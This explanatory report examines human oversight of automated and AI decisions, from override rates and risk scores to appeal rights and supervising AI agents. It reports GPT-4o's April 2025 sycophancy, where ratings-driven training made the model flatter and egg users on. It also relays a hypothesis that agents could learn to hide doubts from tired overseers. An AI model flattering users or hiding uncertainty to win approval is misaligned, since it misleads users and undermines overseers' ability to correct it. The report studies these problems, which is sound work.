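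### What organisations report about their own checks

Surveys of organisations about oversight give a much more reassuring picture. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. In financial services, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous.

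The employers in the recruitment report could truthfully have given the same answers, because their managers did look at a dashboard. The impact assessment notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and concludes that fully automated decisions are rare because people stay involved. The recruitment findings cast doubt on that inference. A survey can establish that an organisation has assigned someone to check outputs, but not whether that person reads the files of applicants the tool has marked red.

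### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong scores

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often didn't follow their screening tool when it was wrong. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to rate the risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

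A technical fault then gave the tool some wrong inputs, for example by returning a zero where a family did have a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones that workers had seen up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it marked by mistake.

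The results of the later visits support the workers' judgement. In the same 11-to-15 range, the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others.

The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly investigated those families less often only at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. A "correct" score here means only what the tool would have calculated from the right data, which may not match the real danger to the child.

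The pattern also does not prove that workers recognised particular scores as wrong. Workers who formed their own view from the call and the records, and gave the score only some weight, would produce much the same figures. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. The workers apparently made up for the fault case by case without finding it, so the county still needed someone to monitor the system as a whole.

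Later research on the same tool is mixed. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) found that workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores would have produced alone. Its results on accuracy were inconclusive, with one analysis finding the tool 4.5% more accurate than the workers who used it and another finding it 2% less accurate. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites interviews and observations in which workers had received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. Some of their overrides may therefore reflect general distrust of the tool.

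### A randomised trial in Colorado

A large county in Colorado tested a similar tool more rigorously. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the teams could choose to look up a risk score from 1 to 20. Their notes show that they did so in at least 73% of cases.

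Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The teams achieved this without investigating more children overall or more of those with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. The tool relied mainly on family history and had no information about the caller's new allegation, whereas the teams knew both. Their notes suggest that when they had a score, they talked more about siblings, custody and recent changes. A family with a long record might get a high score even though the new allegation was minor, and the team could take that into account.

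The trial is strong evidence for giving people a tool, but weaker evidence for adding human review to a tool, because the law did not allow the county to test the tool alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the tool alone would have compared with the teams using it. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, the teams did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

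### Judges who overrode risk scores unevenly

Judges in Virginia were equally free to disagree with an algorithm, but that freedom produced less benefit. In the early 2000s the state's courts began using a risk score to recommend that low-risk, nonviolent offenders receive an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, so the score influenced judges. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use it less over time.

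Many of the overrides involved young defendants. The tool rated them as high-risk because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only four. The judges were arguably right to resist the tool, because it predicted only reoffending and a sentence also has to reflect how much someone is to blame. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the paper, estimate that following the tool strictly would have meant less incarceration overall but harsher sentences for the young.

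Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, though not detectably across the state as a whole.

Alex Albright found a similar problem in a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise it, the racial gap in incarceration widened after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. A single override rate for the whole state would not show either pattern.

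### Information, discretion, workload and incentives

These workplaces differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate what makes review good or bad, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

Discretion alone does not explain much about how reviewers behave. The Virginia judges had wide discretion and used it unevenly, while the Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop the highest-scoring cases and still dropped about a third of them. Reviewers need the power to disagree with a system, but they can still be wrong when they use it.

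Independent information seems more important. The Allegheny workers could consult the original records, and many had learned to make these decisions before they had the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well. Reviewers also need to know what the tool measures. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with their risk tool, and 22% said they were unfamiliar or slightly familiar with it.

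Reviewers get little use from information they have no time to read. The UK managers could open a red candidate's answers but often did not. In Colorado, about a quarter of the team discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, and the tool's benefits were concentrated in those discussions and in other complex cases.

In March 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had first picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and rejected the claim that its doctors deny requests without examining them. A few reviews may have been careful, but at that average doctors could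 not have read most of the patients' files.

Incentives affect which mistakes reviewers try to avoid. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score may protect a judge from those consequences. This could explain why sentences for sex offenders fell after Virginia introduced a separate score for them, even though the state had designed the score to allow longer sentences. A hiring manager has less to fear from either kind of error, since she will probably never learn how a rejected applicant would have done.

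### Why an override rate proves little

Many organisations could calculate how often their reviewers override the AI, and the figure looks like a measure of oversight. Suppose recruiters override 2% of a hiring tool's decisions, or 20 in every 1,000. At least three very different situations would produce that number:

| AI's accuracy | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Overrides | Errors after review |
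|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 99% | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

In the first row, the reviewer catches every error and adds none. In the second, she catches one error in five, and 80 people still receive the wrong decision. In the third, she misses every error and adds 20 of her own.

The algebra shows why the rate cannot separate them. With e for the AI's error rate, d for the reviewer's catch rate and f for her rate of wrong overrides, as before:

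override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The employer knows the left side of the equation but not the three quantities on the right. A higher rate would not show whether the oversight was good either. Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for an alternative to jail or prison, but to assess their oversight we would need to know which defendants they denied an alternative and why.

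### Records that would tell the cases apart

The employer could estimate d directly by planting errors. If it hid 50 among the applications, the reviewer in the first row would catch all 50, the one in the second about ten, and the one in the third none. Adding cases the tool is known to have scored correctly would give an estimate of f. The fault in Allegheny County was in effect an accidental test of this kind.

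A blind second review, in which another recruiter judges a random sample of applications without seeing the score or the first recruiter's decision, helps to estimate e. The sample has to include decisions that the first recruiter accepted, because those contain the errors the recruiter missed. If the employer sampled 200 of the 980 accepted decisions, an ideal second reviewer would find no errors in the first situation, about 16 in the second and about two in the third. But real reviewers make mistakes and can disagree about close cases, so the employer would also need to know how often two recruiters disagree when neither has seen a score.

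Time per case is easy to record, and a very short time can rule out a proper review, as 1.2 seconds does for a medical file. But a long time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else, or read it carefully and still missed the error. A log of which files the reviewer opened would also help. In the ICO's case study, it would show that the manager hardly looked at the candidates marked red.

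Outcomes after an override can show whether the reviewer was right to disagree. Colorado's hospital records made this check possible because they covered children whether or not the county had investigated. Among children with the highest score whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the score and about 0.1 above when they had it. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07), but it suggests that teams with the score were better at judging which high-risk cases they could safely leave.

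Employers can judge only some of a recruiter's decisions by what happens afterwards. If she overrides an applicant's low score and he gets the job, his later performance is some evidence of whether she was right. The employer gets no such evidence about the applicants she rejects, whatever their scores, unless it interviews some of them anyway.

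## Explanation, feedback and appeal: rules and records

Rejected applicants can tell an employer about mistakes it would otherwise miss. Companies tend to call any report of a mistake "feedback", but they may use it in three very different ways. They may treat a rating, such as a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, as a training signal and pool it with many others to adjust the system. They may treat a message as a complaint and repair a fault, for example when an applicant writes that the online form lost his list of courses. Or they may treat it as an appeal and reconsider their decision about the person who sent it.

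Suppose an employer asks every applicant to rate the process from one to five stars. The applicant who scored 41 gives it one star, and the average falls from 4.20 to 4.19. The employer can truthfully say it collects feedback from applicants, but he is still rejected.

### How user ratings made GPT-4o worse

Ratings can also mislead the developer that collects them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

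OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring the responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

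An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks whether to quit his job tomorrow and start a business. A candid answer scores 6 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 5.9 to 4.5. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 6.0 to 5.6. This can happen even when users rate honestly, because they report that they liked the answer before they find out whether it was good advice.

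Before OpenAI launched the update, a few of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The company went with the users' response and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". More ratings would not have helped, because they would have come from people judging the same thing at the same moment.

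User feedback was more useful as a source of complaints. OpenAI monitored early use, including user reports, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user tests looked good.

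All of this helped later conversations, but OpenAI's account describes no remedy for someone who had already acted on bad advice. Giving a thumbs-down did not entitle that person to a reply. A chatbot's advice is not a decision about the user, so there may have been nothing to reverse. An employer that rejected an applicant, by contrast, could still change its decision.

### The right to contest a decision and to know the reasons

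Since 2018, EU law has required more than a way to give feedback on some automated decisions. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to make a solely automated decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute must contain its own safeguards. Article 22(3) sets no deadline for the review and no grounds for reversing the decision. It also doesn't include a right to an explanation, which appears in the GDPR's preamble, and lawyers long disputed whether anyone could enforce that right.

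A dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month largely settled the question. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the poor rating.

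In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", gives them a genuine right to an explanation of such decisions. In the Court's view, this information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), because someone who does not know the reasons for a decision can hardly contest it. The organisation must explain what it actually did with the person's data in a form that she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

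The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. The applicant with 41 points might be told, "Without the gap in your employment you would have scored 56, and the pass mark is 50." He could then explain what he did during the gap. A list of 200 weights would be more complete but probably less useful to him.

CK could not easily tell whether the agency's explanation was true. This worried the Vienna court that had referred the case, because the agency's information did not match the decision. The court's expert wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the months before and after her own, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice did not require all of this, but it said the agency must explain how it reached the result it actually used. If the agency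 believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that protected trade secrets in every case.

The ruling states the right strongly, but the case shows how hard the right can be to use. An Austrian court made a final decision in CK's favour in October 2019. The city council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough. More than five years later, CK still needed another decision from the court in Vienna, because the Court of Justice does not decide the dispute itself, as its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long, and a job applicant could not wait that long for an answer.

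### What the Dutch authority expects of an explanation

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published a draft of practical advice on applying these principles. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft distinguishes between a general explanation, which an organisation should offer everyone, usually before the decision, and a personal one, which it provides on request. The general explanation covers how the process works and which kinds of data it uses. The personal explanation has to include the data that mattered in that person's case, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the decision.

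The Dutch DPA's draft recommends starting an explanation with a short overview and letting people click through to the details. It rejects vague words such as "may" and "possibly", following an Amsterdam court ruling. Its example of bad practice is a message telling someone he was refused a loan because he "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" (PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026)). The better version names the amount he asked to borrow as the most important factor.

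The draft says that no existing technique seems to explain the decisions of the most opaque models well enough to meet this standard, so an organisation must find out before using such a model whether it can meet its duties. A large language model's explanation of its own decision does not count, because the model can produce a plausible reason but cannot inspect the parameters that produced the answer. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank CVs could therefore have a fluent explanation for every applicant's ranking without any of them being valid.

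A good explanation can reveal discrimination as well as an error in one person's file. The draft describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically refused him. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The explanation he received contained the kind of facts that a claimant needs to shift the burden of proof under EU equality law. According to the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

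These rights help only people who know about them. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published the same month, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, PPC Land reports. The authority planned to publish its final guidance later in 2026, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's conference notice for a workshop on the draft.

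### When a person made the final decision

If a recruiter properly reviews a score before she rejects someone, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicant loses the GDPR's specific right to contest it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions, including in recruitment, that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output and that significantly affect someone in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

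Article 86 does not require anyone to review the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. This reading of the article's purpose is sensible, but a job applicant who understands exactly why the employer rejected him may still have no one to appeal to.

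It is also unclear whether applicants can use the article yet. The EU's amendments of July 2026 postponed only parts of the Act, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) stresses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 is outside the chapter whose main sections the EU delayed. But the provision that classifies recruitment tools as high-risk is in that chapter and does not apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then, and an applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the Act's list of uses, which already includes recruitment.

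### Complaints against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates appeals in more detail than either the GDPR or the AI Act, although it covers online platforms, not employers. Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain, free of charge, after a platform removes their post or suspends their account. If the complaint shows that the decision was unfounded, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform may not leave the decision entirely to software. Most small companies are exempt.

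Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The user pays little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. Like the ombudsmen Bovens describes, the body cannot enforce its decision, so the platform can refuse to restore the post.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban sort such arrangements into four types of contestation, based on two distinctions. The first is whether the law spells out the procedure in rules or sets a general standard and leaves the details to others. The second is whether the law gives people only a procedure or also a substantive right that the original decision can violate.

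Article 22(3) of the GDPR is closest to a procedural standard. It requires the employer to let people contest decisions but gives no test for when a decision is wrong. A reviewer can reread the application, agree with the tool and send a refusal. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is closer to a rule, and it also gives the user something to dispute, since the platform has to justify its decision under the law or its own terms. Equality law gives a rejected applicant a strong substantive right, but the applicant usually has to pursue it in court.

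Detailed rules also have drawbacks. A deadline that works for appeals over deleted posts may be far too long for a patient who needs treatment this week, and people can flood an easy complaints system with bad complaints. But a deployer that writes its own procedure has an interest in keeping appeals down. Some American rules, such as Colorado's right to human review, already go further than the GDPR's general wording. California excuses some businesses from offering an opt-out if they provide an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

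### Building a system that people can challenge

A right to appeal is of little use if the software was not designed to support appeals. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Kars Alfrink and colleagues drew on earlier research to list five features of a system that people can challenge: built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over automated decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinise the system.

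In hiring, interactive control could mean showing an applicant what the tool has extracted from his CV and letting him correct it before the tool scores him. That would have revealed the missing box for recent courses without an appeal. Scrutiny by outsiders matters because an applicant sees only his own score. A trade union or equality body could find the penalty for employment gaps if it could submit pairs of test CVs. The framework also covers how organisations develop and monitor the system, including quality checks after deployment. It is a synthesis of proposals for what might make a system contestable, and does not measure whether people who use such a system get better decisions.

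Even with these features, an appeal has several stages, and the applicant needs all of them to work. The table follows him through one.

| Stage | What the applicant needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that software scored him and that he can appeal | The rejection email mentions neither |
| Explanation | The reason for the 41, in words he understands | He reads only that he was a "weak overall fit" |
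| Submission | A simple way to send his arguments and new evidence | The form has no room for his course certificate, or he fears that the employer will mark him as difficult |
| Review | A reviewer who sees the original application and the new evidence | She sees the tool's inputs and repeats its mistake |
| Decision | Power to change the result and a test for when to do so | She agrees that the penalty is odd but thinks company policy requires it |
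| Remedy | An interview, if the job is still open | The employer has hired someone else |

Even if every stage works, the applicant can win his appeal too late to get the job. Under the GDPR, an employer normally has a month to answer his request for an explanation, and can take up to two more if the request is complex. If he asks on the day of the rejection, gets his answer after 30 days, takes a week to write his appeal and waits another 30 days for the decision, he wins on day 67. If the employer filled the job after six weeks, it can offer him only an apology, compensation or an interview for the next opening. The employer could shorten the process considerably by including the explanation in the rejection email, since the tool has already calculated the 15-point penalty by then.

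### How many appeals succeed

Appeals change many moderation decisions on online platforms. The European Commission reported that since 2024 people in the EU have used platforms' internal complaint systems to challenge about 165 million moderation decisions, and that the platforms reversed around 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. It also reported that in the first half of 2025 independent dispute settlement bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

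Fifty million reversals is a large number, but platforms made billions of moderation decisions over the same period, many about spam that nobody would defend. The 30% therefore does not mean that platforms get three decisions in ten wrong. The higher rate at the independent bodies could mean that outsiders are more willing to correct a platform, or that only users with strong cases take their appeals that far.

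Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance plans for people covered by Medicare, the US programme for older and disabled people. The plans often require doctors to get approval before treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for approval in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed just over 80% of those. These figures combine denials by people and by software, so they can't be used to judge AI specifically.

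The reversal rate of about 80% covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't show that about 80% of all denials were wrong. Suppose, in round numbers, that an insurer denies 100,000 requests, patients appeal 10% of the denials, and the insurer reverses 80% of those. It has reversed 8,000 denials and upheld 2,000, and nobody has looked again at the other 90,000.

Assume for the moment that the insurer decided every appeal correctly. If all the unappealed denials were right, 8,000 of the 100,000 denials were wrong. If all of them were wrong, the total would be 98,000. With a for the share of denials that people appeal, r for the share of appeals that succeed, and u for the share of unappealed denials that are wrong:

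share of all denials that are wrong = a·r + (1 − a)·u

The insurer knows a and r, but most of the answer depends on u.

| Unappealed denials that are wrong (u) | Wrong denials among the 90,000 | Wrong denials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 8,000 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 12,500 |
| 20% | 18,000 | 26,000 |
| 80% | 72,000 | 80,000 |

Doctors probably appeal when they think they will win, and some denials are so clearly correct that nobody appeals them, so u may well be lower than 80%. But it could still be worryingly high, because patients may be too ill to appeal, may not know that they can, or may pay for the treatment themselves.

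The assumption about correct appeals is doubtful too. An insurer may reverse a denial that was reasonable at the time because the doctor has since sent a missing test result. It may also wrongly uphold a denial, particularly when its own staff decide the appeal.

Estimating u requires reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department did something close to this, reviewing a random sample of 250 denials of prior approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Of the denied requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them.

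If 13,000 (13%) of the 100,000 denials in the example were wrong, including the 8,000 the insurer reversed, the other 5,000 would be about 5.6% of the unappealed denials. This is only an illustration, because it mixes a real figure from 2019 with invented ones. But it shows that most denials can be correct even when 80% of appeals succeed, and that thousands of people could still go without treatment they were entitled to.

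### Using appeals to repair the system

Appeals are better for identifying kinds of error than for counting errors. Suppose 12 of the 60 applicants with a gap in their employment appeal, and the employer reverses nine of the rejections, each time because the applicant had used the gap for something relevant. If the reviewers record the reason for each reversal, and not only "reversed", the personnel manager can see that most of the reversals have the same cause.

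She could then ask the developer to run the paired-CV test. If the test confirms the problem, the employer can remove the penalty and rescore all 60 applications, including those of the 48 people who never appealed. Rescoring only the appealed applications would help only applicants with the knowledge and confidence to complain. The developer should also tell its other customers, since their applicants may be losing the same 15 points.

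Using the results of appeals directly as training data is riskier. Only rejected applicants appeal, so a tool trained only on successful appeals would get many examples of people it had wrongly rejected and none of people it had wrongly invited to an interview. It could then drift towards inviting weak candidates. If graduates appealed more often than other applicants, the tool might also become more lenient mainly towards people who resemble graduates. As with the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o, each appeal could be accurate while the appeals as a whole misled the developer. An employer that wants to retrain its tool would need to add a random sample of uncontested decisions, including invitations.

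## Supervising AI agents: usage data and incident reports

An appeal can help a rejected applicant because the employer can still reopen the file. But an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result, and some of those steps cannot be undone.

Suppose the employer replaces its scoring tool with an agent and asks it to fill a vacancy. For each of 400 applicants, the agent opens the CV, looks up the courses listed in it, updates a spreadsheet, writes an email and sends it. That makes 2,000 actions, and a recruiter who spent ten seconds checking each would need about five and a half hours. If she checked them only afterwards, she could still correct the spreadsheet, but any mistaken rejections would already have been sent.

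Checking only the finished work would miss some errors. If the agent mixes up two applicants with the same surname at an early step, the spreadsheet and the emails will match and look correct. The developer also cannot test for every such mistake in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list all the sequences it might follow.

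### Five ways to supervise an agent

Organisations can combine several arrangements, which make quite different demands on the person in charge.

| Arrangement | What the overseer does | What she needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Accepts or refuses every step beforehand | Attention for hundreds of requests | She clicks "approve" without reading |
| Approval of a plan | Reads the intended steps once, before the agent starts | The ability to foresee where the steps lead | The agent departs from the plan |
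| Limited permissions | Decides which files, accounts and websites the agent can reach | Technical knowledge of its surroundings | The limits have a gap, or are so tight that staff remove them |
| Monitoring | Watches the work and stops it if necessary | A reliable alarm and a stop button that works | The harm happens before she reacts |
| Review of logs | Reads the record afterwards | A complete and truthful record | The harm is irreversible, or the record is too long to read |

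Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can avoid the requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous actions, but someone has to configure each new capability. Users can also turn off all the requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

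Approving a plan takes less time, but the plan is only a prediction of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. The recruiter might approve the step "email unsuccessful applicants" without knowing which applicants the agent will count as unsuccessful.

She could instead let the agent read CVs and fill in the spreadsheet without her approval, but withhold permission to send anything until she has seen the full list of rejections. This replaces 2,000 approvals with one batch. She still has to check 400 decisions, as she did with the scoring tool, so she will have the same shortage of time and the same tendency to accept the machine's answer.

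### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows which of these arrangements people choose. The company analysed Claude Code sessions and, separately, nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers run on its models.

People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

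Anthropic concludes that experienced users are shifting from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which does not necessarily mean they are giving up oversight. That is plausible, though an interruption rate, like an override rate, doesn't show how many bad actions people missed. Many interruptions also had little to do with risk. In a sample of 500,000, users most often wanted to supply technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks that need more input.

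Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, or people may have checked less, but the rising success rate favours the first explanation.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Of these stops, 11% were requests for approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches. Such questions are useful when the agent is uncertain in the cases where it is likely to be wrong, but they do not prevent errors that it treats as correct. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

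In the customers' data, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures may be too high, since Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It classified 0.8% of all actions as irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would mean four approvals a day instead of 500 for an agent that takes 500 actions a day, if the software could reliably identify them.

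But the average is a poor guide to work outside software engineering. Almost half of the actions were in that field, where people can test a change before releasing it. The recruitment agent's 2,000 actions include sending 400 emails, so 20% of them are irreversible.

Anthropic argues that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in avoiding such a rule, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its argument. Anthropic would rather ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene. That standard is better but harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to test whether overseers would notice a bad action rather than just count approvals.

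### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse with use, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform a month before the paper appeared.

Their argument begins with a user who wants the agent to finish her task but is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts. Programmers, for example, may assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the skill and the understanding of the situation she would need to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system can do, the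 less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the agent's training may reinforce the decline. Suppose a tired recruiter approves an agent's work when the report is smooth and confident, but sends the same work back when the report lists three doubts. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains the agent on them, later versions will mention fewer doubts, and tired recruiters will be more likely to approve their work. Users' ratings of GPT-4o misled OpenAI in a similar way, but nobody has yet shown that this feedback loop occurs in agents on the market.

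The evidence for the rest of the argument is also uneven. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. It cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence about supervising an agent. Programmers' complaints that supervising agents is stultifying are more relevant, but they don't measure how many errors programmers miss. Spatola found that people who had come to rely on direct answers were worse at detecting later failures. This is firmer support, though the study concerned chatbots.

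A direct test would be to plant the same errors in the work of people who had used an agent for a month and people who had used one for a year, then compare how many each group caught. There are plenty of possible participants, since Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

The paper proposes remedies for both developers and deployers. Developers could make users record their own view before they see the agent's output, require explicit verification before a consequential step, and group related actions so that people can review them together. Software could check whatever needs no judgement. Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also remove volume targets and choose overseers who gain nothing from an approval.

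Mitchell and colleagues also want deployers to monitor the overseers, for instance by planting errors or checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to evaluate staff.

Recording a view first did not improve the physicians' accuracy in the heart-sound experiment, so that proposal needs testing before anyone relies on it. Breaks, rotation and planted errors look more dependable, because they do not require a tired person to recognise that she is tired. But they cost money. An employer whose recruiters work without the agent one day in five gives up about a fifth of the time it hoped to save.

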